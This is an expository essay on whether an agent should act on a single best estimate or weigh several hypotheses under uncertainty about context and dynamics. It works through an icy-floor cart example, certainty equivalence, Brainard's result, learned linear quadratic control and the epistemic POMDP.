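# Acting on one estimate or on several hypotheses under uncertainty about context and dynamics

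## What it means to act on one estimate or on several hypotheses

An agent is uncertain about context when it has to act without knowing which situation it is in, and about dynamics when it doesn't know what its actions will do there. The agent may be a person, a company, a robot or software. For example, a central bank sets an interest rate without knowing how strongly borrowers will respond, and a delivery cart drives onto a warehouse floor that may be icy. Researchers in decision theory, control engineering, economics and machine learning all study this problem, mostly using their own field's terms.

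An agent can act as if its best estimate of the situation were true, or it can consider several hypotheses and look for an action that makes sense given all of them. Acting on one estimate is simpler and requires less computation. It often works just as well, but sometimes it fails badly, even when the estimate is very probably right.

### Context, dynamics and hypotheses

The context is the set of features of the situation that stay fixed while the agent acts, affect what it should do, and may be hidden from it. For the cart, the context is the condition of the floor. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gives two other examples. How a diabetes patient's sugar levels change depends on age and gender, and a visitor's path through a website depends on who the visitor is, which the site often does not know. The dynamics are the rule by which the agent's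 actions change the state of the world, such as how far the cart rolls after it brakes from a given speed.

The context often determines the dynamics. Hallak and colleagues express this with the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a probability p(y | x, a) of reaching state y when the agent takes action a in state x. A contextual Markov decision process is a function that assigns one such process to every context, with the same states and actions in each. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) narrows the definition by holding the reward rule constant, so contexts differ only in their dynamics. The cart's problem fits this narrower definition because a collision is equally bad on any floor, and ice only makes it more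 likely.

The assumption that the context stays fixed does not always hold. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) separates problems in which the context is drawn once per episode from problems in which it changes during the episode, either randomly or in response to the agent's actions. Controlling a cart on a floor that freezes during the crossing is harder than controlling it on a floor that was icy from the start.

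A hypothesis, which many writers call a model, is one complete candidate account of the context or the dynamics. Completeness matters because ice, for example, changes braking, cornering and acceleration all at once, so a single skid bears on every other prediction the cart makes. Hallak and colleagues state formally that in a contextual process, determining one transition probability determines all of them, whereas many methods for planning with uncertain dynamics let each probability be wrong independently of the rest. The hypothesis set contains the hypotheses that the agent still takes into account when it chooses an action, and may hold just two, "dry" and "icy", or a great many. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a pool of 100 neural networks, each trained separately on the same recorded data to predict what follows an action. The method draws a subset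 of the pool and maintains a probability for each network in that subset.

These probabilities, once updated on the evidence so far, form the posterior. Bayes' theorem, the starting point of *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018), multiplies the probability each hypothesis had beforehand by the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the floor is icy on 4% of mornings, and shines on 80% of icy mornings and 30% of dry ones. If the cart's camera detects a shine, the product is 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 for ice and 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.288 for a dry floor. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.1 and 0.9. The shine has raised the probability of ice from 4% to 10%, but a dry floor is still far more probable.

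Evidence is ambiguous when it fits several hypotheses that call for different actions. If the hypotheses all call for the same action, the agent is still uncertain but has nothing to decide. Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in an Uncertain World*, mention that we may be unable to tell a mug from a cup when the handle is out of view. The difference matters to a robot about to grip the handle, but not to someone pouring coffee. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, make a similar point about models that are wrong. A statistician who fits a bell curve to data from an exponential distribution may still estimate the mean well if the sample is large, but the estimated probability that a value falls in a given interval can be far off.

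Economists often use "ambiguity" differently, to mean uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown, as opposed to risk, where they are known. Their standard example is the Ellsberg paradox, which Watson and Holmes recount. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and drawing a red ball wins $100. People tend to treat the two urns differently, although they have equal value under any reasonable prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) uses the word in this sense and describes learning as reducing ambiguity to risk. By this definition the cart faces only risk, because its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are known. Its situation is still ambiguous in the sense defined above, because a dry floor and an icy one call for different speeds.

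### Ways of picking a single estimate

A point estimate is a single value or hypothesis that the agent uses in place of everything it is unsure about. It may be the most probable hypothesis (the posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori estimate), the probability-weighted average of the possible values (the posterior mean), or one hypothesis drawn at random, with each hypothesis's chance of being drawn equal to its probability.

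Statisticians choose among such summaries according to the loss they assign to errors. If the loss grows with the square of the distance between estimate and truth, the mean is best, and if it grows with the distance itself, the median is best. *Maximum a Posteriori State Path Estimation* (2014) derives both as decisions that minimise expected loss, and discusses the mode as a limiting case. According to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), one should in principle choose the value that maximises a utility function, but in practice people usually take the mean or the mode, and often the mode because it is easier to compute. Neither squared nor plain distance accounts for the harm of a collision, so an estimate that is optimal under either can still be a poor basis for driving decisions.

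The average has its own defect, since it can be a value that the evidence rules out. Suppose a narrow post is equally likely to stand one metre to the left or one metre to the right of the centre of the cart's path. The cart is a metre wide, so driving straight ahead is safe either way. The average position of the post is the centre of the path, where it certainly is not. A cart that takes this average for the truth will stop unnecessarily or swerve, and half the time it will swerve towards the post. The most probable position does not help much. If "left" has a probability of 51%, a cart that treats the matter as settled may keep well over to the right for extra clearance, even though there is a 49% chance that the post is there. Acting on a randomly drawn position leads to the same swerve, to a randomly chosen side.

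Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. The problem arises whenever there is a gap between the possible answers. The standard example in Carreira-Perpiñán (2011), *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models*, is a robot arm. Several sets of joint angles can put the hand in the same place, but the average of two of those sets may put it somewhere else. Carreira-Perpiñán keeps every peak of the distribution as a candidate and uses further evidence, in his case the continuity of the movement, to choose among them. In his experiments, random sampling did consistently worse than methods based on the mean or the modes. Those experiments tested filling in missing data and scored methods by squared error, so they provide little evidence about drawing a hypothesis at random in order to act, which can be useful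 when an agent can learn over many attempts.

Averaging actions is a different mistake from averaging hypotheses, though the two can lead to similar failures. *ZipDrift* (2026) examined 800 situations in which an automated car has to get past an opponent's car. In 53.4% of them, there were safe steering corrections on both sides of a band of corrections that led to a crash. In a symmetric test case, a method that minimised squared error produced a correction inside the crash band because it averaged passing on the left with passing on the right. The position of the opponent's car was not in doubt, so the failure came from averaging two good actions rather than two hypotheses.

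An average can also mislead when it describes a possible state of affairs. Sam Savage's *The Flaw of Averages* describes a drunk staggering along a busy highway, whose average position is the centre line. He would be alive if he stayed there, but because he staggers into traffic, on average he is dead. A banker who heard the story recognised the same mistake in her own budget. If employees sell 200 accounts a year on average, and everyone who sells 201 or more gets a $1,000 bonus, then an employee with average sales earns no bonus, and a budget based on that employee allows nothing for bonuses. But if half the staff sell 201 or more, the bank owes an average of $500 per employee. Selling 200 accounts is realistic, but the budget is wrong because the bonus jumps at a threshold, so the bonus for average sales differs from the average bonus.

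### Committing to an action without committing to a hypothesis

Every agent has to commit to an action. The cart will drive onto the floor at some speed, and it can't choose that speed based on whether the floor is dry or icy unless it knows which it is. Standing still is also an action. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, lists abstaining, perhaps by handing the decision to a human, among an agent's options. He also allows for "safe" actions, which give up peak performance for a result the agent can rely on in any state consistent with the observation.

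An agent can act without committing to one hypothesis. In an example from *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), people crossing a busy street keep several possibilities in mind before they step out. Someone who thinks an approaching car will probably turn off can still wait on the kerb without changing their mind about the car.

An agent can also commit to its next action while leaving later ones open. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) builds this into its planner. Because the agent doesn't know the true context, its first action must suit its whole current belief about the context, but later actions can depend on what a cue reveals. "Brake first, then choose a speed" is an example. Such a plan is a form of probing, which means acting, testing or asking partly to tell hypotheses apart.

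Some designs commit to one hypothesis. The algorithm that Hallak and colleagues propose sorts past runs into a small number of models. It explores for a while at the start of each new run, assigns the run to one model, and follows the policy that suits that model for the rest of the run. The agent therefore doesn't have to plan for every model at every step, but the run must be long enough to identify the context with high probability. For shorter runs, they suggest optimising the worst-case performance over all the models instead.

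### The icy floor, worked in full

The cart from the earlier example has a posterior of 0.9 for a dry floor and 0.1 for an icy one. Driving fast yields a reward of 10 if the floor is dry and −200 if it is icy. Driving slowly yields 6 on a dry floor and 4 on ice. The cart can also test its brakes before it picks a speed. The test subtracts 1 from the reward and reveals whether the floor is dry or icy. The cart then drives at the better speed, so it gets 10 − 1 = 9 on a dry floor and 4 − 1 = 3 on ice.

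| Action | If dry (0.9) | If icy (0.1) | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −200 | −11 | −200 | 204 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Brake test, then the better speed | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 3 | 1 |

A cart that adopts the most probable hypothesis treats the floor as dry and drives fast. Choosing the action that would be best if the estimate were true is called certainty equivalence, and under some conditions it loses nothing. Here, the cart does better than any rival on nine mornings out of ten, gaining 10 each time, but it loses 200 on the tenth, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Drawing a hypothesis at random is barely better. The cart then drives fast nine times in ten and slowly once in ten, regardless of the actual floor, and its expected value is about −9.3. Averaging the hypotheses gives an intermediate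 degree of grip, which matches neither floor and has no column in the table.

Maximising expected value means weighting each result by its posterior probability and picking the action with the highest total. Watson and Holmes trace the axioms behind this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage. Simeone shows that an agent that cares only about the average result needs to retain only the posterior from its observations. Under this rule, the cart should choose the brake test, which has an expected value of 8.4 against 5.8 for driving slowly. The calculation includes what the cart will learn and how it will use that knowledge, so the test is also the Bayes-optimal choice among the three. If the cart could learn the truth with nothing taken off its result, it would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is 3.6 more than driving slowly yields, so the test is worth running as long as it takes off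 less than 3.6.

Worst-case choice, also called maximin, takes the action whose worst result across the hypothesis set is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald gave the rule its first axiomatic treatment, and Watson and Holmes criticize it as extremely pessimistic. Under this rule, the cart drives slowly and never gets less than 4. It skips the brake test if testing reduces its payoff at all, because in the worst case the test reveals ice and the cart drives slowly anyway, with a lower payoff than if it hadn't tested.

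Regret is the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded under the true hypothesis. Hallak and colleagues measure their algorithm's regret against an all-knowing agent that follows the right policy for each context. If the floor is dry, the best possible result is 10, so driving slowly has a regret of 4. If it is icy, the best possible result is 4, so driving fast has a regret of 204. Testing has a regret of 1 either way, because the test itself reduces the result by 1. An agent that minimises its largest regret runs the test because the result is close to the best possible under either hypothesis. The expected-value agent also runs the test, but for a different reason.

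Only the expected-value column depends on the posterior. If the probability of ice fell from one in ten to one in ten thousand, expected value would favour driving fast, but the worst results, the largest regrets and the choices based on them would not change. An average over hypotheses is never lower than the worst case over the same hypotheses, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) states for averages over learned dynamics models. The size of the gap varies, and for driving slowly the average is 5.8 and the worst case is 4.

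Worst-case choice depends instead on which hypotheses the agent includes in the set. Simeone describes an agent that wants the best result it can secure with a chosen probability, and that may choose for the worst case over any set of states with at least that probability of containing the truth. If the chosen probability is 90%, the set {dry} is enough, so worst-case choice ignores the ice and sends the cart across the floor at full speed. If it is 95%, the set has to include ice and the cart drives slowly. The 90% guarantee is valid, since the cart gets 10 nine times in ten, but Simeone points out that it limits only how often things go wrong, not how badly.

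### How small the chance of ice has to be

Suppose the brake test is unavailable, and let p be the probability of ice. Driving fast has an expected value of 10 − 210p, and driving slowly has 6 − 2p. Fast is better only if p is below 1/52, or about 1.9%, so the cart must be more than 98% sure the floor is dry before acting on that hypothesis is better than driving slowly. Slow was already the better of the two speeds before the camera picked up a shine, when the probability of ice was 4%. With the test available, driving fast is better than testing only if the probability of ice is below 1/204, or about 0.5%, and driving slowly without a test is the best choice only if that probability is above 75%.

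Whether it is safe to act on the best estimate depends on how probable the estimate is, and on what the agent gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If the posterior probability of a dry floor stayed at 0.9 but the damage from a fast run on ice were 20 instead of 200, going fast would be better than going slow up to an ice probability of about 14%. A cart without a brake test would then be right to act on its best estimate, since the probability of ice is 10%. If the damage were 2,000, the limit would fall to about 0.2%, and the cart would be wrong to go fast.

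The guarantee that Hallak and colleagues prove for their classify-and-commit algorithm has the same dependence. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a run assigned to the wrong context can lose at most one unit per step, and a small chance of misclassification means a small expected loss. The cart's losses are not capped this way. A correct fast run gains 4 over driving slowly and a mistaken one loses 204, so it takes 51 correct runs to offset one mistake.

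## When acting on the estimate costs little

In many decisions, a mistake does less harm than choosing the wrong speed on an icy floor. If the cart stops two centimetres short of a loading mark, the person unloading it has to reach a little further, and at four centimetres, further still. When the harm grows smoothly with the size of the miss and is the same in either direction, an agent can often act on its best estimate and lose little or nothing by ignoring how uncertain that estimate is.

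### Certainty equivalence in one step

Suppose the floor tilts slightly and pushes the cart sideways by an unknown distance θ. The cart can apply a steering correction u before it sets off, which leaves it θ + u away from its line. The loss is the square of that distance, (θ + u)². Let m and v be the posterior mean and variance of θ.

To find the best correction, write θ as m plus an error that averages zero. Squaring then produces (m + u)², a cross-term equal to 2(m + u) times the error, and the square of the error. On average the cross-term vanishes and the squared error equals v, which leaves

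expected cost = (m + u)² + v.

Only the first part contains u, and it is zero when u = −m. If θ were known, the cart's best action would be u = −θ, so the best action under uncertainty just replaces θ with its mean, m. The variance v still adds to the expected loss, but it adds the same amount for every u, so it doesn't affect the choice.

*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), a survey of monetary policy research, credits the general theorem to Simon (1956) and Theil (1957). The theorem has three conditions. The dynamics must be linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. The loss must be quadratic, like the squared distance above. The uncertainty must be additive, meaning that it shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the agent does.

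The estimate also has to be the mean. Suppose the push is 1 cm to the right with a probability of 0.51 and 1 cm to the left with a probability of 0.49. The mean is a push of 0.02 cm to the right, which can't happen, but a cart that steers against it still has the lowest expected cost, about 1. If the cart steers against the most probable push instead, the cost is 0 when that push occurs and 4 when it doesn't, or 1.96 on average. The mean was a poor guide in the example with the post because the cost of a collision is all-or-nothing.

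A large loss from uncertainty therefore does not mean that the agent should have acted differently. Vansteenberghe cites a 1999 model of the euro area by Peersman and Smets, in which the central bank sees the state of the economy only through noisy measurements. The noise raised the bank's loss from 1.03 to 1.60, an increase of 55%. The optimal rule for setting interest rates stayed the same, except that it used estimates in place of the true values, so extra caution would not have reduced the loss.

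### Several steps, and the separation principle

The one-step argument extends to long sequences of actions. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, show this by working backwards from the last step. If the remaining cost is quadratic in the next state, a zero-mean random disturbance adds cross-terms that average to zero and a squared term that does not depend on the action, so the best action is the same as it would be without the disturbance. That action is also a linear function of the current state, so the remaining cost is again quadratic one step earlier and the argument repeats back to the first step. As long as the disturbances average zero, the best controller does not depend on the rest of their distribution.

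That agent can at least observe its current state. An agent with noisy sensors has to estimate its state as well, and control engineers use the separation principle to solve the estimation and control problems separately. In the standard case, with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter updates the mean of the state after every measurement. The controller then multiplies this mean by the same factors it would apply to the true state.

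Certainty equivalence and the separation principle both hold in that case, but they are different claims. Under certainty equivalence, the controller needs only the mean and can treat it as the true value. The separation principle lets an engineer build the estimator without knowing what the controller is for, and the controller can use everything the estimator supplies, including the variance. A cart that slows down when its position estimate is less certain does not follow certainty equivalence, but its designers can still separate estimation from control as long as the cart's speed doesn't affect how accurate its sensors are.

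In the standard case, with linear dynamics and known noise, the agent's actions do not affect the accuracy of its state estimate, so it gains nothing from probing actions like the brake test on the icy floor.

### Costs, limits and rules that break the equivalence

The equivalence depends on the shape of the cost. Suppose the push is 1 cm to the left or right at even odds, and the cost is the squared distance in centimetres, multiplied by nine on the right because there is a wall on that side. The mean push is zero, so a cart that acts on the mean doesn't steer, and its expected cost is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. If it steers 0.8 cm to the left, it ends up either 0.2 cm to the right, at a cost of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, or 1.8 cm to the left, at a cost of 3.24. Its expected cost is then 1.8. The uncertainty now affects the choice because the cart can lower its expected cost by accepting a larger miss on the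 left in return for a smaller one on the right.

When states or actions have hard limits, acting on the mean disturbance is not always optimal. Chuang and colleagues study linear systems with quadratic costs that must respect such limits under every possible disturbance. Their certainty-equivalent controller uses the mean disturbance to calculate costs but checks the limits against all possible disturbances. It is optimal with one step to go. Over longer horizons, the future cost is piecewise quadratic, and a disturbance may move the system from one piece to another. The controller remains optimal wherever the best action keeps the system within a single piece. For a model of a building heated and cooled through its concrete slabs, their algorithm showed that this region covered the whole operating range, so acting on the mean was optimal even though the formal conditions for certainty equivalence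 did not hold.

Simple rules for central banks are another exception to certainty equivalence. The theorem concerns the best of all possible rules, applied to an efficient estimate that already gives noisy data less weight, so it doesn't justify treating a raw measurement as the truth. Vansteenberghe describes what happened when Peersman and Smets restricted their bank to a rule with two inputs, inflation and the output gap (the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain). Once the bank measured the gap with error, the best weight on the gap fell from 1.58 to 1.41, and the best weight on inflation rose from 1.53 to 1.65. When the gap's standard deviation exceeded 1.15%, the bank did best to ignore the gap.

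### When the effect of the action is uncertain

The economist William Brainard (1967) described the best-known exception, in which a policymaker doesn't know how strongly its own instrument works. If a central bank is unsure how borrowers will respond to a higher interest rate, the effect becomes more uncertain the further the bank moves the rate. The uncertainty is no longer additive, because the size of the rate change multiplies it.

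Let the agent aim for a result of 1 with an action u whose effect is b, so that the cost is (1 − bu)². Suppose b is 0.5 or 1.5 at even odds. The mean of b is 1, and an agent that takes the mean for the truth chooses u = 1. It then misses by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and its expected cost is 0.25. In general, if b has mean m and variance v,

expected cost = (1 − mu)² + vu².

The variance now comes multiplied by u², so a smaller action reduces it. Here m is 1 and v is 0.25, and the expected cost is lowest at u = m/(m² + v) = 0.8. The agent falls short of its target by 0.2 on average, which costs 0.04, and the uncertainty costs 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. The total is 0.20, a fifth less than the 0.25 that the point estimate yields. (Choosing for the worst case gives u = 1 in this example, the same as the point estimate.)

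The loss from acting on the point estimate depends heavily on how uncertain b is. In every row below, b has two equally likely values with a mean of 1, and doing nothing gives a loss of 1.

| Possible values of b | Cost of acting on the mean (u = 1) | Best u | Cost of the best u | Loss from acting on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
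| 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 or 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.56 |

An agent that knows the effect of its action to within 10% gains almost nothing from caution. If the effect may be zero or twice the estimate, acting on the mean is no better than doing nothing, and if the action may backfire, acting on the mean is worse than doing nothing.

Most of the estimates for real monetary policy that Vansteenberghe collects fall near the top of this scale. Estrella and Mishkin (1999) allowed for uncertainty about every coefficient in a small model and found that the central bank should reduce its response by 2.5%. In the one-step example, a reduction of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16% of the mean effect, and ignoring the uncertainty would raise the expected loss by about 0.0006. Rudebusch (2001) found that uncertainty about the effect of interest rates had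 a negligible effect on the best policy rule. But Sack (2000), using a more flexible model with an unrestricted rule, estimated that parameter uncertainty could explain a considerable part of why the Federal Reserve moves its rate gradually. Rudebusch replied that such rules fit chance features of the estimated coefficients too closely.

Uncertainty can also justify stronger action. Söderström (2002) treated the persistence of inflation, rather than the effect of policy, as uncertain and found that the central bank may do best to respond more aggressively, because acting quickly reduces its uncertainty about future inflation. An agent that scales back its actions just because it is uncertain may therefore do worse than one that ignores the uncertainty.

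The small corrections also depend on the model having the right form, with only its coefficients in doubt. Rudebusch pointed out that his result depended on policymakers having optimised within the model he used. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), whose work Vansteenberghe also reviews, compared four models of the American economy and treated the coefficients in each as known. Elaborate rules tuned to one model often performed poorly in the others. Using point estimates of a model's coefficients may therefore do little harm, even though choosing the wrong model can be harmful.

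### Controlling a system with learned dynamics

Brainard's problem has a single step, but when an agent controls a system over a long run, a small error in its model may affect every later state. Much of the research on unknown dynamics has therefore built in protection against model error. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that in one standard problem the agent can do better without this protection once its model is accurate enough.

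In this linear quadratic control problem, the next state equals A times the current state, plus B times the action, plus random noise. The agent has to estimate the matrices A and B (tables of numbers) from data. The cost is quadratic in the state and the action, and the agent tries to minimize its average over an endless run. B is uncertain, like Brainard's b, so certainty equivalence doesn't hold exactly. The agent still uses the controller that would be best if its estimates were correct. If the errors in the estimates of A and B are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the average cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true system by at most a constant times ε².

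The extra cost grows with the square of the model error because the true cost is a smooth curve, nearly flat around its minimum at the ideal settings. An error of size ε in the model shifts the controller's settings by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and a small shift raises the cost only roughly in proportion to its square. In Brainard's example, likewise, if b is really 1.1 and the agent acts as if it were 1, it misses the target by 0.1 and the cost is 0.01.

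The extra loss from acting on an estimate grows with the square of the estimate's error, which is reassuring only when the error is already small. Doubling the error quadruples the extra loss, and in a system with feedback the loss soon grows even faster. Suppose the cart's distance from its lane doubles at every step unless it steers, each step adds a random bump with a variance of 1, and steering carries no penalty. The cart estimates that one unit of steering moves it by one unit, so it steers back by twice its current distance to cancel the drift. If the true effect of steering is 1 + e, each correction leaves −2e times the old distance, and the average squared distance settles at 1/(1 − 4e²), compared with 1 if the true effect were known.

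| Error e in the estimated effect of steering | Extra cost from trusting the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 or more | grows without limit |

The first doubling of the error multiplies the extra cost by a little over four, and the second by about nine. At an error of 0.5, each correction leaves the cart as far off as it was before, so the effects of the bumps accumulate and the cart never settles.

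The guarantee that Mania and colleagues prove also holds only below an error threshold, which is very small for some systems. One version of their constant contains the fifteenth power of a number, always at least 1, that measures the size of the system's matrices. They note that a longer formula could improve on this, but they show that no single threshold can work for all systems. If an action has only a tiny effect on a state that won't settle by itself, that effect may be zero in a slightly wrong model, and then no controller can stabilise the fitted system.

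Dean and colleagues had earlier proposed a robust controller, designed to tolerate errors in the fitted model. The bound on its extra cost is proportional to ε, which is worse than ε² when ε is small. But the bound has much milder constants and applies to larger errors, where the certainty-equivalent controller isn't guaranteed to keep the system stable. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. This agrees with earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues, in which the certainty-equivalent controller performed better at small errors but needed a more accurate model to work at all. Dean and colleagues also tried a robust design that guaranteed only stability. When the model was accurate enough, the stability requirement had no effect, and the design was equivalent to the certainty-equivalent controller.

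The case for acting on the point estimate gets stronger with more data. The error in A and B typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. This reduces the bound on the robust controller's extra cost by a factor of ten and the bound for the certainty-equivalent controller by a factor of a hundred.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that learns while it acts. Mania and colleagues analyse one that re-estimates its model from time to time and acts as if the latest version were true. It also adds random variation to its actions, a crude form of probing, so that it keeps learning. Variation with variance σ² adds about Tσ² to regret over T steps. The squared model error is then about 1/(σ²T), which adds about 1/σ² over the same period. Setting σ² to 1/√T makes both terms about √T, so total regret is of that order.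 For a robust controller whose losses are proportional to the error, the best balance gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the two figures are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing the √T result, which is close to the best possible rate. An older method also achieves that rate by acting on the most favourable model consistent with the data, but it must repeatedly solve an optimisation problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The point estimate is therefore easy to compute and nearly optimal here, although it depends on the added variation. Without enough exploration, an agent that acts only on its latest estimate may never converge on the right one, and adaptive controllers can also become unstable.

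The squared bound extends to systems with noisy sensors, where the agent must also learn a model of its sensors. This is consistent with Doyle's classic theorem that optimal controllers for such systems have no guaranteed safety margin. Doyle ruled out a margin that would hold for every system, while the tolerance that Mania and colleagues calculate depends on the particular system and may be tiny.

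### Re-estimating each period and acting as if certain

Economists defend point estimates in a similar way for households and firms that learn about an economy as they go, using David Kreps's idea of anticipated utility. In each period, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem and then plans as if it would never revise them again. A household that puts the chance of a bad year at 20% plans its savings as if the chance will always be 20%. If a bad year raises its estimate to 25%, it makes a new plan in the same way.

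A fully Bayesian household would also plan for its own changes of mind. It would have to work out how each possible run of good and bad years would change its beliefs and choices, which makes the problem much larger. In *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, Cogley and Sargent (2008) calculated the exact Bayesian choice in a problem with unknown transition probabilities and compared it with two shortcuts, anticipated utility and the rational-expectations approximation. The rational-expectations approximation assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities from the start.

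In several examples about smoothing consumption over good and bad years, Cogley and Sargent found that anticipated utility approximated full Bayesian decisions better than rational expectations did. The rational-expectations shortcut misrepresents the market price of risk, the extra return investors require for bearing risk. In the working-paper version of the article, both the anticipated-utility agents and the full Bayesians put a higher price on risk than agents who know the probabilities. An agent can therefore ignore its future learning and still respond in the right direction to its present ignorance, but not if it treats its estimate as settled knowledge from the outset.

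An agent that uses anticipated utility expects, by definition, never to change its mind, so it places no value on information. On the icy floor, it would assume that it would drive slowly whatever the brake test revealed. It would therefore value the test at 5.8 − 1 = 4.8 and skip it, although the test is worth 8.4. This error matters less in a savings problem, because a household usually learns nothing about its future income from the amount it saves.

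Even there, a household that knows it may become more pessimistic about the future could want a larger buffer of savings than one that treats its current view as final. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, prove that a savings problem with this kind of learning has a unique optimal policy. They also give an efficient way to compute it, which they use to study how learning interacts with precautionary saving. Where such methods are available, the difficulty of the full calculation is a weaker reason for acting on the current estimate alone.

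Re-estimating also can't repair a model that leaves out something important. Vansteenberghe reviews a group of models in which a central bank does what anticipated utility describes. In Sargent's 1999 version, the government repeatedly fits a relation between inflation and unemployment, chooses the best policy for the latest fit, and learns from the results. The true relation shifts with expected inflation, which the fitted one leaves out. Sargent traces the rise and fall of American inflation through changes in this estimate. Primiceri (2006) fitted a related model to American data, with policymakers who re-estimate the economy every period and treat the results as true. These models describe how a government could respond optimally to each new estimate and still produce high inflation, because changing the coefficients could not add the missing expectations to its equation. Neither model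 is direct evidence of what officials believed at the time.

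## When an unlikely hypothesis should decide the action

The governments in Sargent's and Primiceri's models went wrong because they trusted an equation that left something out. An agent can also go wrong when its estimate is very probably right, if the action it chooses would do enormous harm in the unlikely case that the estimate is wrong.

1. An action that is best under a probable hypothesis may lose far more under an improbable one than it gains when the probable one is true.
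2. An agent that acts on a point estimate ignores the probability of every other hypothesis, and also what its action would lose if one of them were true.
3. It therefore makes the same choice however large that loss is.
4. So unless the agent is certain, there is no limit to how much worse its choice can be than the best one available.

Suppose the estimate is wrong with probability ε. Compared with a safe alternative, acting on the estimate gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. The expected advantage of acting on it is (1 − ε)G − εL, which is negative whenever L/G exceeds (1 − ε)/ε.

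| Confidence in the estimate | Acting on it is a mistake if the loss exceeds the gain by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 |

On the possibly icy floor the factor was 51, so 90% confidence in a dry floor was far too little.

Real losses are limited. The harm a cart can cause is confined to the cart, the shelves and the people near it, so at some level of confidence it becomes safe to act on a point estimate. That level depends on the size of the possible loss, which a point estimate leaves out, so the agent has to consider the loss at least once to find out whether ignoring it is safe.

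### Drawing a world and hiding which one

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. The robot can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. In the zoos where it trains, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would work better.

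The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot doesn't know how to read every map, which has the same effect as hiding the otters. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, the full state is a pair (M, s), where M is a complete world with its own dynamics and rewards and s is the ordinary state within it. The agent sees s but never M. Each episode begins with a random draw of M from the posterior, and M stays fixed until the episode ends.

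The real world stays the same between episodes, but the random draw is useful because a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real, unknown world, given the evidence so far. Both are the average of the policy's returns in the possible worlds, weighted by the posterior. The best policy in the epistemic POMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal. This holds only if the agent's prior was right, so an agent with a poor prior can solve its epistemic POMDP perfectly and still do badly in the real world.

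The hidden draw doesn't matter if one policy is best in every possible world. However, Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is best in nearly every world can be much less safe.

### Right in 99 worlds out of 100

The proof uses two worlds and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 per step in the common world and loses c per step in the rare one, which has probability ε. Let ε be 0.01 and c be 200.

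| Policy | Common world (0.99) | Rare world (0.01) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 1 | −200 | −1.01 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | −100 | −0.505 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always switching is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but an agent that tosses a coin at every step has a higher expected reward. Switching has an expected reward of 1 − (c + 1)ε per step, and the coin-tosser gets half of that. Both figures are negative when c is greater than 1/ε − 1, which is 99 here, so however small ε is, a large enough c makes switching worse than tossing a coin. The coin-tosser does better only because it takes the dangerous action half as often, and an agent that never takes it does better still.

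None of the policies in the table learns during the run. An agent that can see and remember its reward can switch once, then carry on if it earned 1 or stay from then on if it lost 200. The first step has an expected reward of −1.01 and each later step 0.99, so the agent can expect about 97 over 100 steps. Such an agent should try the action that is best in the common world, as long as it is ready to stop after a loss.

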